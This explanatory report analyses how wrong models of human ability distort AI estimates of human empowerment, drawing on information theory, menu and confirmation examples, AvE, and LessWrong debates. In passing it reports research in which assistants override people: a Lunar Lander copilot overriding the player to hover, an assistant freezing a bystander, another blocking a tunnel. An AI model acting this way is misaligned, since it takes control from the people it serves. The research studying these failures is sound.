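# How wrong models of human ability distort estimates of human empowerment

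## What empowerment measures and where the person enters the calculation

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in *Empowerment* (2005), while looking for a general-purpose drive that an organism or a robot could follow when it has no particular task. The idea is close to the advice to keep one's options open. An agent in an open field has more empowerment than an agent in a cell, whatever either of them wants.

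Researchers have since applied the measure to the people an AI assists. The assistant can try to raise a person's empowerment, for example by moving obstacles out of the way or finishing routine lines of code, while the person still chooses the goal. As far as they knew, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) were the first to use this approach successfully with real users, in *AvE*.

An assistant can't measure a person's empowerment directly, so it has to calculate it. The calculation requires a capability model, which is a set of assumptions about which actions and action sequences the person can carry out, how reliably, how fast and how far ahead. If a robot's capability model assumes that a wheelchair user can climb stairs, the robot will calculate a gain in empowerment when it clears the way to a staircase, even though this does little for the person. Such a mismatch between model and person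 is usually called misspecification. Tuning the model's parameters removes some mismatches, but others remain because the model has the wrong form.

### The definition

The definition of empowerment comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication channels. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. For outcomes with probabilities p(x), entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

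Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write A for a person's action and S for the state of the world afterwards. Then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who already knows the action. If the action settles the state completely, nothing remains, and the mutual information equals H(S). If the same thing happens whatever the person does, the mutual information is zero.

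This quantity depends on how often the person takes each action. Someone who always presses the same button conveys nothing by it, even if all the other buttons work. Klyubin and colleagues removed the dependence by taking the largest value that any pattern of action could produce, which is known as the channel capacity:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, p(a) is the probability of choosing the sequence a, and S is what the agent's sensor registers after the last action. The number n is called the horizon. The agent is assumed to have "free will" and may perform any sequence.

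Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, a survey of the first years of this research, that in a world without chance, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, calculated this for an agent that can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells at each step on an endless square grid. The agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment grows with the horizon from 2.32 bits to 3.70 and then 5.93.

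Empowerment can fail to distinguish good positions from bad ones when the horizon is too short or too long. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room can score the same as an agent in an open field. With a horizon long enough to reach every cell of a 100-cell maze, every position scores the same 6.64 bits.

### Four buttons and four rooms

Suppose a panel has four buttons that each open the door to a different room, and empowerment is measured over a single press. A person who always hits the button they aim for can bring about any of four outcomes, so they have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.

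Now let the person's hand slip. With probability e, a press lands on one of the other three buttons, each as likely as the others. Somebody who knows which button the person aimed for is still unsure whether the hand slipped, which is worth H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e) bits. In the fraction e of cases where it did slip, there is the further question of which of three wrong buttons it hit, worth log₂ 3 bits. The buttons are all alike, so the best pattern is to aim for each equally often, which keeps H(S) at 2 bits. Subtracting gives

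capacity = 2 − H(e) − e log₂ 3

At e = 0.1 this comes to about 1.37 bits, and at e = 0.3 to 0.64 bits. A slip rate of one in ten therefore reduces the person's empowerment by nearly a third, and a rate of three in ten reduces it by about two thirds. At e = 0.75 the person presses every button equally often, whichever one they intended, so the capacity is zero.

Such slips and tremors are execution noise, the difference between the action a person intends and the action that results. Execution noise lowers the capacity only if the modeller includes it in the channel by letting A stand for the button the person *aims for*. An assistant may well have only a log of the buttons that were pressed. If A stands for those presses, the slip happens before the channel begins, and every recorded press opens its own door. The calculated capacity is then 2 bits again, even though the person ends up in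 the wrong room three times in ten.

A person can also make choice errors, pressing the wrong button with perfectly steady hands because they are tired or have confused the rooms. The maximisation excludes these errors because capacity is the most that any pattern of pressing could achieve, whatever pattern the person actually follows. Salge and colleagues explicitly require that whoever chooses the action be free to act, not bound by a behaviour strategy. Someone who presses buttons at random therefore has the same 2 bits of empowerment as someone who picks the right one every time.

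A common way to write choice error down is the Boltzmann choice model, in which people choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one:

p(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The parameter β is the choice precision. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the option they value most. Choices depend only on the product of β and the option values, so β means little without the scale of those values. If the room the person wants has value 1 and the other three have value 0, a person with β = 1 presses the right button 48% of the time, and a person with β = 3.3 presses it 90% of the time.

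The second person reaches the wanted room as often as the person whose hand slips one time in ten, and both people's mistakes fall evenly on the other three rooms. No one could tell the two apart from a record of which rooms they wanted and which they reached, but one has a capacity of 2 bits and the other has 1.37 bits.

The two models give different error rates when some mistakes are worse than others. If one of the unwanted rooms has a value of −1, say because it is full of smoke, the slipping hand still opens it 3.3% of the time. The Boltzmann chooser opens it only about 0.13% of the time, because that model makes worse mistakes rarer. Real confusion may not follow this pattern. Someone who has mixed up two doors will walk into the smoke at a rate that doesn't depend on how harmful it is.

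### Where assumptions about the person enter

The formula has no separate term for the person, so the person's abilities enter through the modeller's choices about the action set, timing, noise, knowledge, planning, the horizon, and the sampling policy.

The person enters the calculation most obviously through the action set. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening all four gives the person no more than opening two. The robot can work this out only if it has the correct size for the person. Their gridworld simulation made the simpler assumption that the person could move into any adjacent free space.

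The formula counts steps, so its result depends on the step length the modeler chooses. On the open grid, an agent that moves once per tick can reach 61 cells in five ticks. A person who needs two ticks per move completes only two moves in that time and can reach 13 cells, so their empowerment is 3.70 bits rather than 5.93.

The panel of buttons shows how noise affects the exact calculation, but approximations can handle noise less well. For their user study, Du and colleagues replaced channel capacity with a quick substitute that measures how widely the end states of simulated runs spread out. They acknowledge that it relies on noise being uniform and small relative to the effect of the actions. When that assumption fails, the substitute counts the scatter from a shaky hand as control.

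The person's knowledge enters the calculation at both ends of the channel. Klyubin and colleagues ended the channel at the agent's own sensor, so effects the agent cannot perceive do not count. When they put a pushable box on the grid, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box for an agent that could see it, but stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere for an agent that could not. Du and colleagues end the channel at the state of the world instead, which in effect assumes that the person notices every change.

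The person also has to know what the actions do. Suppose somebody rewires the four buttons at random every morning. A person who has seen the new wiring diagram has 2 bits of empowerment. For a person who has not, each button is equally likely to open any room, so the capacity is zero, even though the hand and the doors are the same. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that, on average, knowing more about the situation can raise empowerment and never lowers it.

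Assumptions about planning can overstate or understate a person's ability. The standard calculation considers every possible sequence of actions, and on the grid there are nearly ten million sequences of ten moves, far more than any person looks through. But it also assumes that the agent carries out each sequence to the end without responding to what happens along the way, whereas people observe and adjust as they go.

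Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, show how much this second simplification can matter. They placed a simulated agent in front of a narrow bridge with deadly water on both sides and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Empowerment calculated over fixed scripts fell towards the middle of the bridge, because so many scripts end in the water. When the agent could react to each gust, empowerment rose steadily towards the open ground on the far side. Without wind, the two methods agree exactly. Tiomkin et al. note that the reactive calculation also counts some influence of the noise itself, beyond what the agent's own actions contribute, so the size of the gap should be interpreted with care.

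Du and colleagues use a fixed horizon, measured in steps, that the experimenter picks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) draws the number of steps at random from a distribution that favours the near future. Either choice is also a claim about how far ahead the person's actions can still make a planned difference.

The last assumption is easy to overlook because it looks like a computational detail. Exact maximisation is impractical outside small problems, so researchers simulate what the person might do and where it leads, and the simulation needs a rule for picking actions. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulate people who pursue goals by fixed rules, and they concede that real people may adapt their behaviour.

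*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in place of the person. The coding assistant learns to complete text that the language model can predict easily and to stop where the text becomes hard to predict, on the reasoning that the programmer's real decisions begin there. The language model does not represent a programmer who finds the predictable part difficult or would have written it differently.

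### Why an assistant would maximise empowerment

The main alternative is to infer what the person wants and help with that. This works well if the assistant has the right list of possible goals. Du and colleagues tested what happens when the list is wrong, using a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal.

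When the assistant had two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference always succeeded, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the pair, and to 50% when the assistant treated every cell as a possible goal. These failures happened because the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal and the person stopped beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence to correct itself. An assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time without any list of goals, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

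That comparison makes the measure look somewhat better than it is, because the simulated person headed straight for the goal and could make every move that the assistant assumed. There is less evidence from real people. In a study with 18 participants, Ellis and colleagues found that programmers preferred the empowerment-trained assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. Preference and acceptance are reasonable measures of a coding tool, but they do not show whether the estimate of the programmers' empowerment was right.

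An assistant of this kind needs some account of what the person can do, even though it can work without a model of what the person wants. Researchers disagree about what that account should include. Some think every available action should count, as in the 2005 definition, and use random rollouts (simulated runs of randomly chosen actions) as a practical estimate. Others think only what people actually do should count. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* takes the second view and uses effective empowerment, which is the information that a person's actions carry about future states under their actual behaviour.

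In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity ignores the limits of human rationality. They want those limits modelled explicitly, for instance with the Boltzmann choice model. They replace capacity with goal-attainment power, which counts the goals a person could attain, weighted by how reliably the person would attain each.

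## What goes wrong when the person is overrated or underrated

Goal-attainment power depends on how reliably a person chooses, which someone has to estimate. Heitzig and Potham describe two situations that are simple enough to show what goes wrong when that estimate is inaccurate. In one, a robot decides how many options to offer a person. In the other, it decides how often to ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. The formulas below are theirs, but the calculations with wrong estimates were made for this report by putting numbers into those formulas.

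### Menus that are too long or too short

Suppose an assistant offers k options that each lead to a different goal. The person wants one of them and follows the Boltzmann choice model, with a value of 1 for the wanted option and 0 for the others. The probability of picking the right one is

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Each goal on the menu adds p^z to a sum, where z is a number above 1 that makes reliable goals count for more than unreliable ones. The logarithm of the sum is the person's power in bits:

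power = log₂ k + z log₂ p

A longer menu raises the first term because it contains more goals, and lowers the second because the person picks the wrong option more often. The best menu length is about (e^β − 1)/(z − 1) options. Heitzig and Potham consider z = 2 the natural choice, which gives about e^β − 1 options.

Take a person with β = 2, who is about seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular one of the others. The best menu for this person has six options. An assistant that works with a different β offers a different menu:

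| Assumed β | Options offered | Calculated power (bits) | Actual power (bits) | Person gets the option they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 88% |
| 2 (correct) | 6 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 60% |
| 3 | 19 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 29% |
| 4 | 54 | 3.80 | −0.31 | 12% |

The assistant that assumes β = 4 calculates that it has given the person 3.80 bits, but it has actually left them with less than zero. The assistant that assumes β = 1 offers two options. The person handles these well but can no longer reach the other four goals.

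Unlike channel capacity, this measure can be negative. With 54 options, the sum is 54 × 0.122², or about 0.81, and the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. A person who will get the same outcome whatever they do has a power of 0 bits, so the measure ranks the long menu below having no choice at all. The lowest possible score for k goals is −log₂ k, which applies when each goal comes about with probability 1/k regardless of what the person does. Heitzig and Potham interpret that case as "nature" having all the power and the person having none.

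The person with 54 options, however, gets what they want 12% of the time, more than six times as often as they would by picking at random. Their score is negative because the measure puts so much weight on reliability. If z were 1, the same menu would score 2.72 bits, and no menu would be too long. So the penalty for long menus comes from z as much as from the person's mistakes.

The table seems to show that overrating is worse, but its first and last rows are not equally wrong. One is off by 1 and the other by 2. An error of 1 in either direction costs about the same, leaving the person with 0.63 or 0.69 bits. This is no accident. Let r be the number of options offered divided by the best number. For z = 2, the loss in bits is

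loss = log₂[(r + 2 + 1/r) / 4]

The loss is the same for r and 1/r, so the measure gives no advantage to caution. Offering either twice or half as many options as the person can best use loses 0.17 bits.

Success rates show a similar pattern without relying on z. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of the six goals on the best menu. They succeed 29% of the time with either 19 options or two, because they make more mistakes with 19 and four of the goals are missing with two.

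When errors are large, overrating can do more harm than underrating. A menu can't have fewer than one option, so at worst underrating leaves this person with a single option and 0 bits, a loss of 1.09 bits. Overrating has no such limit, and once a menu is very long, each further doubling of its length adds almost another bit to the loss.

The symmetry also disappears for other values of z. With z = 3, offering four times the best number loses 1.00 bit and offering a quarter of it loses 0.75. With z = 1.5, the order reverses, and the losses are 0.38 and 0.50. Heitzig and Potham prefer z = 2 partly because it makes the range of possible scores symmetric around zero. That reason concerns how to interpret the scale and has little bearing on which mistakes an assistant should try hardest to avoid.

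The calculated power in the table keeps rising with the assumed β, even where the actual power falls. If training rewards high calculated power and can adjust the model of the person, it will therefore favour a model that overrates them. Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour.

### Whether people can ignore surplus options

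One objection is that people can ignore some of the options on a long menu, as channel capacity assumes. The maximisation can give any action a probability of zero, so an extra option never lowers the result, and 54 distinct options give a capacity of 5.75 bits. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot that maximised capacity would offer as many options as it could.

Whether the objection works depends on how people ignore options. Some people may discard unwanted options at a glance. Someone who can discard half of the unwanted options, without ever losing the one they want, chooses like a person whose β is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Their best menu grows from six options to 14. A menu of 54 is still too long for them, since it gives 1.36 bits compared with 1.99 for the best menu. β already measures this kind of ignoring, among other things, so it changes the right value of β but not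 the formula.

Other people may read the first six options and choose among those. They have 1.09 bits whether the assistant offers six options or 54, but 0.46 bits fewer with a menu of two. For these people the objection holds, and only underrating does harm. Experiments on too much choice can help show which description is closer to how people behave.

Tuning β may not be enough when, for example, a person reads only six options. If they are equally likely to want any of the goals, they get what they want from a menu of 54 options 6.6% of the time. An assistant that fits the Boltzmann model to this success rate estimates β ≈ 1.3 and cuts the menu to three options. This removes options the person could have used, even though their problem was the order of the list.

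*Human irrationality* (2021) found a similar problem in simulations where a robot had to infer what a person wanted. When the person was irrational in some other way, assuming a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10 harmed the robot's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a poor reward nearby because they can't see a better one further away. The robot then concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

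Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that fitting β to each person's behaviour, instead of fixing it in advance, improved inference even for people with systematic biases. This result is more hopeful, but the two findings are compatible because a fitted β can compensate for part of a mismatch. In the menu example, a fitted β still leaves the person 0.20 bits short.

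### Asking for confirmation

In the other situation, a person wants the robot to do A or B. The robot decides in advance to act once the person has given the same answer k times in a row (one order and k − 1 confirmations). At each step the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε. If the answers in a round disagree, the round starts again. If they are all wrong, the robot does the wrong thing and the game ends.

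Waiting has a cost, so a discount factor γ reduces the value of success a little at each step. The discounted probability of getting the right result is

success = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k q)

where q = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k is the probability that a round ends in disagreement. Heitzig and Potham take γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 as their example, and the best policy is then to ask for one confirmation. Here is what happens to that person if the robot assumes a different slip rate:

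| Assumed slip rate | Confirmations | Robot does the wrong thing | Average number of steps | Discounted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 10% (correct) | 1 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 49% | 0 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |

Overrating the person by assuming a slip rate of 1% leads to a loss of 0.073, while underrating them by assuming 30% leads to a loss of only 0.006. The first loss is about 13 times as large here because overrating lets through mistakes that nobody can undo, whereas underrating wastes a step or two. The gap narrows when delay is penalized more heavily. With γ = 0.98, the losses are 0.059 and 0.021.

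But underrating the person can do as much harm as overrating them. A robot that assumes a slip rate of 49% expects the person's answers to be almost random. More confirmations would then add delay but hardly any accuracy, so the robot asks for none, exactly as if it had overrated the person. Heitzig and Potham note that the number of confirmations can first rise with the error rate and then fall.

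The size of the gap also depends on a small modelling decision, whether to discount the first round. In an earlier version of the example, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) did not discount it. The best policy is then to ask for two confirmations. A robot that assumes a 1% slip rate still asks for one and loses 0.004, while a robot that assumes 30% correctly asks for two. The factor of 13 is therefore not a general estimate of how much worse overrating is.

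Heitzig and Potham also claim that a robot maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation. This is true if the person's mistakes are choice errors, which capacity leaves out. If they are slips and the modeller includes them in the channel, this robot would have a reason to ask too, because one confirmation raises the capacity of the person's order from 0.53 bits to about 0.90, ignoring the delay.

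### When a wrong estimate does no harm

In the confirmation example, the person's true slip rate is 10%, and the right policy is for the robot to ask for one confirmation. The robot follows this policy for any assumed rate between about 1.1% and 13%, so it can underestimate the person's mistakes by a factor of five without doing any harm. If it assumes a rate of 1%, it switches to a different policy, and the full harm appears at once.

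In general, an error in the capability model matters only if it changes which action the assistant ranks highest. An assistant that picks the action with the highest calculated power can still choose correctly when its estimate of that power is far too high or too low. Judging a capability model therefore requires knowing both how large its prediction errors are and which decisions are close enough for those errors to change the outcome.

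The rule does not fully apply to Heitzig and Potham's robot, which follows a Boltzmann model itself and so does not always take the top-ranked action. The distances between its scores matter as well as their order, so only an error that adds the same number of bits to every action's score is certain to be harmless.

The rule also fails if the assistant uses power as a minimum standard, because the calculated value itself then has to be right. Suppose the assistant may do anything that leaves the person with at least 1 bit. The menu of 54 options passes with a calculated 3.80 bits, although the person's actual power ends up below zero.

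An error that would be harmless with only one person can change who gets help when there are several. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have less. For example, a robot might be able to give one extra bit to either of two people. The first has 1 bit, but the robot's model overestimates this as 3. The second has 2 bits, which the model estimates correctly. The robot helps the second person because its model shows them as having less power. With a correct model, it would have helped the first.

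### Whether it is safer to underrate people

Researchers who study how robots infer people's goals have examined the same two errors, and they advise guessing too low rather than too high. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with different values of β in small grid worlds and had a robot infer which rewards they were pursuing. Overestimating β made the robot's inferences much worse when people made many mistakes, while underestimating it did much less harm.

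A menu of six options shows why. Suppose the person presses the wrong option, and the robot has to guess which one they wanted. If it assumes β = 4, it assigns 92% probability to the option they pressed and 1.7% to the one they wanted. With β = 1, the figures are 35% and 13%, so a few more observations can still correct the mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

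*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) studies errors about which actions a person can perform. In its example, someone steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee upright, but the best they can manage spills three quarters of the cup. At worst, a robot that overrates this person assumes that they could have kept the cup level and concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. The worst result of underrating them is that the robot learns nothing about their goal, because it assumes that they could have done nothing else.

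In another test of the idea, ten students taught a robot arm three tasks. A method that compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements came closer to what the students wanted than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything. The study is small, and the students' limits came from the controls and from noise that the researchers added. Another method also underrated the students but did worse than the first, so underrating them only partly explains why the first did best.

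*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) reports a related pattern in simulations of people who can choose what kind of feedback to give. A robot did badly when it wrongly treated that choice as deliberate. But assuming the true level of deliberateness did not always lead to the best decisions.

This advice does not carry over directly to empowerment. A robot that underrates a person while inferring their goal keeps several explanations open and can wait for more evidence. An assistant that underrates a person while calculating their empowerment acts on that low estimate, by shortening the menu or leaving a path blocked, and the person loses options they could have used.

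Feedback could reveal either error. An assistant that assumes β = 4 predicts that the person with 54 options will get what they want 51% of the time, but the real figure is 12%. One that assumes β = 1 predicts 73% for the menu of two, where the real figure is 88%. Comparing these figures requires knowing what the person wanted. Ghosal and colleagues could do this because they gave people known goals and collected five responses for each of four goals. An assistant designed to work without knowing anyone's goals cannot make this comparison in ordinary use. It also gets no evidence about the options it has removed, because nobody can choose them.

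## The view that every available action should count

An assistant that misjudges how well someone chooses may remove options they could have used. It can avoid that mistake by counting everything the person is able to do and leaving the choice to them, without judging how well they choose. Counting every available action in this way applies the original definition of empowerment to somebody else.

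There is a good case for counting every available action, because people value options they never use. Someone who has never taken a building's fire exit still loses something when the landlord bricks it up, but a measure based on their habits would register no loss. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, although it does not intend to jump.

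This approach also gives people who choose badly the same options as people who choose well. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to cut the menu to three options for someone who reads only the first six. People also change, so someone who ignores an option this year may want it next year.

The same empowerment calculation works for many bodies and situations. Salge and Polani wanted robots to protect people without having to interpret a word like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. In one simulation, a laser beam stops a person from walking across a room but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so they can pass, and low when the robot stands right next to them and gets in their way. The robot prefers to block the beam only when the person is close enough to walk through it, and it needs no rule about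 lasers to do so.

The robot still needs a model of the person. Salge and Polani note that it must recognise the person and represent which actions they can take and what they can perceive. The model does not include how the person chooses.

### Cannell's argument and the cryptocurrency problem

Jacob Cannell goes further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay posted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. He argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because it can empower people instead. His main premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that nearly all long-term goals require the same means, such as health, knowledge and wealth.

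In the comments, Cannell states the argument using a discount factor, which reduces the weight of each later moment. As the factor approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and the best plan for increasing a person's power becomes nearly the same as the best plan for achieving their goals. He adds that human values drift, so errors in a model of those values compound over time. Cannell accepts that the two plans don't converge for someone who wants to die.

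Cannell also admits that counting every action can go badly wrong. Anyone with a keyboard could type a string of characters that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, if they knew which string to type. Channel capacity treats this money as no harder to reach than money in the bank. He concludes that a good calculation would probably include only the states that a physical being with limited computing power could realistically reach.

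Accounting for what the person knows doesn't fully solve this problem. When somebody rewired the four buttons every morning, a person without the wiring diagram had a capacity of zero because they lacked information. But the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet follows mathematically from a public key that is often visible to everyone. By the definition of entropy, a person who has seen the public key has no uncertainty left about the secret one, even though they can't work it out in any reasonable time. Information theory doesn't measure how hard something is to compute.

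### The child and the stair fence

In another LessWrong thread, Cannell (identifiable because he refers to his own write-up of the idea) and a critic argued about whether an assistant should model human irrationality. The critic pointed out that people often accept restrictions for safety, such as fences at the top of stairs and limits on the sale of dangerous drugs. Cannell replied that these restrictions can increase empowerment, because death and disability take away far more options than a fence does.

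The critic answered that a rational person would avoid such simple mistakes anyway, so an assistant would need a model of human irrationality to see the benefit of a fence. The critic thought building that model would involve most of the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and asked how to specify that the AI should empower someone with human-level rationality rather than an ideal decision-maker.

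Cannell responded that modelling irrationality is unnecessary and "generally a mistake". He gave the example of a child who doesn't understand what a stair fence is for. If the AI used the child's own model of the world to calculate the child's empowerment, the fence would seem only to reduce it. He argued that the AI should instead use its own, better model, which includes the fact that the fence prevents injury.

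The AI in this example might contribute knowledge of what a fall does and skill in choosing where to go. Suppose the child can reach eight places in the room and also the foot of the stairs, where they would lie hurt and unable to do anything. The child's channel capacity is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits without the fence and log₂ 8 = 3 bits with it. An AI maximising channel capacity would therefore leave the stairs open even if it knew all about the injury, because the fall counts as one more outcome that the child could bring about.

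The AI favours the fence only if it also considers how likely the child is to fall. After a fall, the child has 0 bits of empowerment. If the probability of a fall is f, the child's expected empowerment without the fence is (1 − f) × 3.17 bits, which is less than the 3 bits with the fence once f exceeds about 5.4%. For an adult who never falls, the same calculation favours no fence, although the AI knows just as much about injuries.

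The example therefore supports using the AI's knowledge of consequences, but not assuming that the child chooses as skilfully as the AI would. A child with that skill would stay away from the edge and need a fence only in case they tripped. Cannell might reply that a rough accident rate is enough, and that estimating one doesn't require a theory of irrationality. That may be true for stairs, but the accident rate is still an assumption about the person, and it has to differ between a child and an adult.

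### How AvE estimates a person's options

AvE was an early attempt to put this view into practice. Du and colleagues trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward:

reward = ordinary reward + c × estimated human empowerment

The ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts. In the gridworld, empowerment was estimated as the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks across 1,000 sampled simulation runs.

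Their user study required a faster method. Participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags, while an AI copilot adjusted their commands. Counting final positions makes little sense in this game, because positions are continuous and nearly every run ends somewhere slightly different. The program instead simulated ten runs with random controls from the lander's current state, and used the variance of the final positions (how spread out they were) in place of empowerment.

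Variance can rank situations differently from a count. Eleven equally likely end points, evenly spaced from 0 to 10, have a variance of 10, while two equally likely end points at 0 and 10 have a variance of 25. Variance therefore ranks the two points higher, even though they have only 1 bit and the eleven points have 3.46 bits.

The substitute's assumption of uniform noise matters because the total variance combines variance from the different actions with variance from chance. If chance adds the same amount everywhere, the ranking of situations doesn't change. But if the air is gusty in one part of the sky, the copilot earns a reward for steering into the gusts.

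The substitute performed worse than the count even in the gridworld. When blocks surrounded the person in the centre, the person needed an average of 6.71 steps to reach the goal with the substitute and 4.8 with the count. In another test, where the person started in a corner, one of 100 trials failed. Du and colleagues attribute such failures to the measure's inaccuracy, which can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal.

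In Lunar Lander, the 20 participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the empowerment term. They also found that the empowerment copilot made parts of the game easier and reported somewhat more control over the lander, but the difference in control was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of survey questions. Their comments suggest that the empowerment copilot made the lander more stable but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters.

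AvE helped people land, but this doesn't show that it measured their abilities correctly. The human and the copilot controlled the same lander, so ten random runs of its thrusters cannot show which abilities were the person's and which were the copilot's.

AvE also relied on some knowledge of the person from the start, since the robot in the four-door illustration had to know the person's size.

### Random movement as a model of people

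Random rollouts assume that people choose each move at random and never act on a plan, even though the method may seem to assume nothing about how people choose. As a result, they can greatly underestimate what someone with a goal can do.

In the open grid, a person has five possible moves at each step and can reach the cell five steps to the east by walking east. Five random moves lead there once in 3,125 attempts on average, so 1,000 random runs have a 27% chance of finding it. For the cell ten steps away, 1,000 runs have about a 1 in 10,000 chance. A count based on these runs mostly covers the area around the person's starting point.

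Random rollouts can also overrate people, because every action in the set gets its turn whether or not the real person can perform it.

Yang and colleagues used an even weaker model of the person. They define empowerment using the way the simulated people behave, which is to plan a path to a goal. But their estimation procedure varies only the person's first move and then has everyone, including that person, move at random for two more steps. On the open grid, a person has log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits of empowerment if they can carry out any sequence of three moves, but 0.71 bits if they choose one move and the next two are random. Estimates made this way might still rank situations correctly, but they are a poor measure of how much a person who plans can do.

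When calculating channel capacity, the modeller treats only one person as choosing freely. Everyone else in the same space becomes part of the environment, so the modeller must also specify how they will behave.

Yang and colleagues studied this situation in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that was trained to help only the user. They counted how often the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have done. Each condition had 100 layouts:

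| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise user empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Once freezing was possible, the goal-inferring assistant disempowered the bystander in almost every layout. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. They think the other assistant had no such incentive because its empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random. The rate at which that assistant disempowered the bystander fell by four percentage points, which is within the sampling error.

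This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the two assistants had different objectives as well as different expectations of the bystander. There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Salge and Polani note that unpredictable agents lower the empowerment of those around them. If a randomly moving bystander can get in the user's way, freezing the bystander should make the user's actions more effective and raise the user's empowerment. A clearer test would change only the assistant's model of the bystander.

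Salge and Polani describe an earlier experiment in which a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game tried to preserve its own empowerment. The companion assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, including shooting it. This random model made it too wary of the player, so it stayed out of the player's line of fire and tended to avoid the player. When the researchers had it assume that the player would not kill it, it became less inclined to flee.

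### How far ahead to look

The choice of horizon, which Salge and Polani call the "central free parameter" of the calculation, is also disputed. A robot with a short horizon might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it can't account for the value of an environmental law that restricts people now to prevent damage decades later.

A short planning horizon can also make an assistant obstructive. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which a large reward lay at the end of a tunnel. The agent had few possible moves inside the tunnel, so an assistant with a short horizon blocked the entrance. With a longer horizon, the assistant got out of the way.

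But a long horizon can lead to hoarding. Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong commenter, objected to Cannell that an AI of this kind would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. A different commenter said that a short cutoff makes the assistant short-sighted, while a long one keeps the person from ever spending any money.

Adjusting the horizon doesn't resolve this. Suppose a person is considering spending $100 on dinner. Over the next minute, the money gives them few options, so losing it would barely change the score. Over ten years, they could do many things with it, so keeping it scores higher. The enjoyment of the meal doesn't count toward the score at either horizon.

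Cannell replies that people often convert one kind of power into another, for example when they spend money on an evening with friends. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception. He proposes either using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, or matching the assistant's discount rate to the person's own. Both remedies require a model of what the person wants, at least for the near future, and avoiding the need for such a model was one of the main attractions of empowerment.

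When Du and colleagues set the weight c too high, the Lunar Lander copilot tended to override the player and hover in the air, since landing would have ended the player's ability to move. One commenter took this as evidence that human empowerment is unsafe to maximise. Cannell answered that the game is too short, and that landing would be the best way to preserve the pilot's options if fuel were limited and the pilot could go on living for years after a safe landing.

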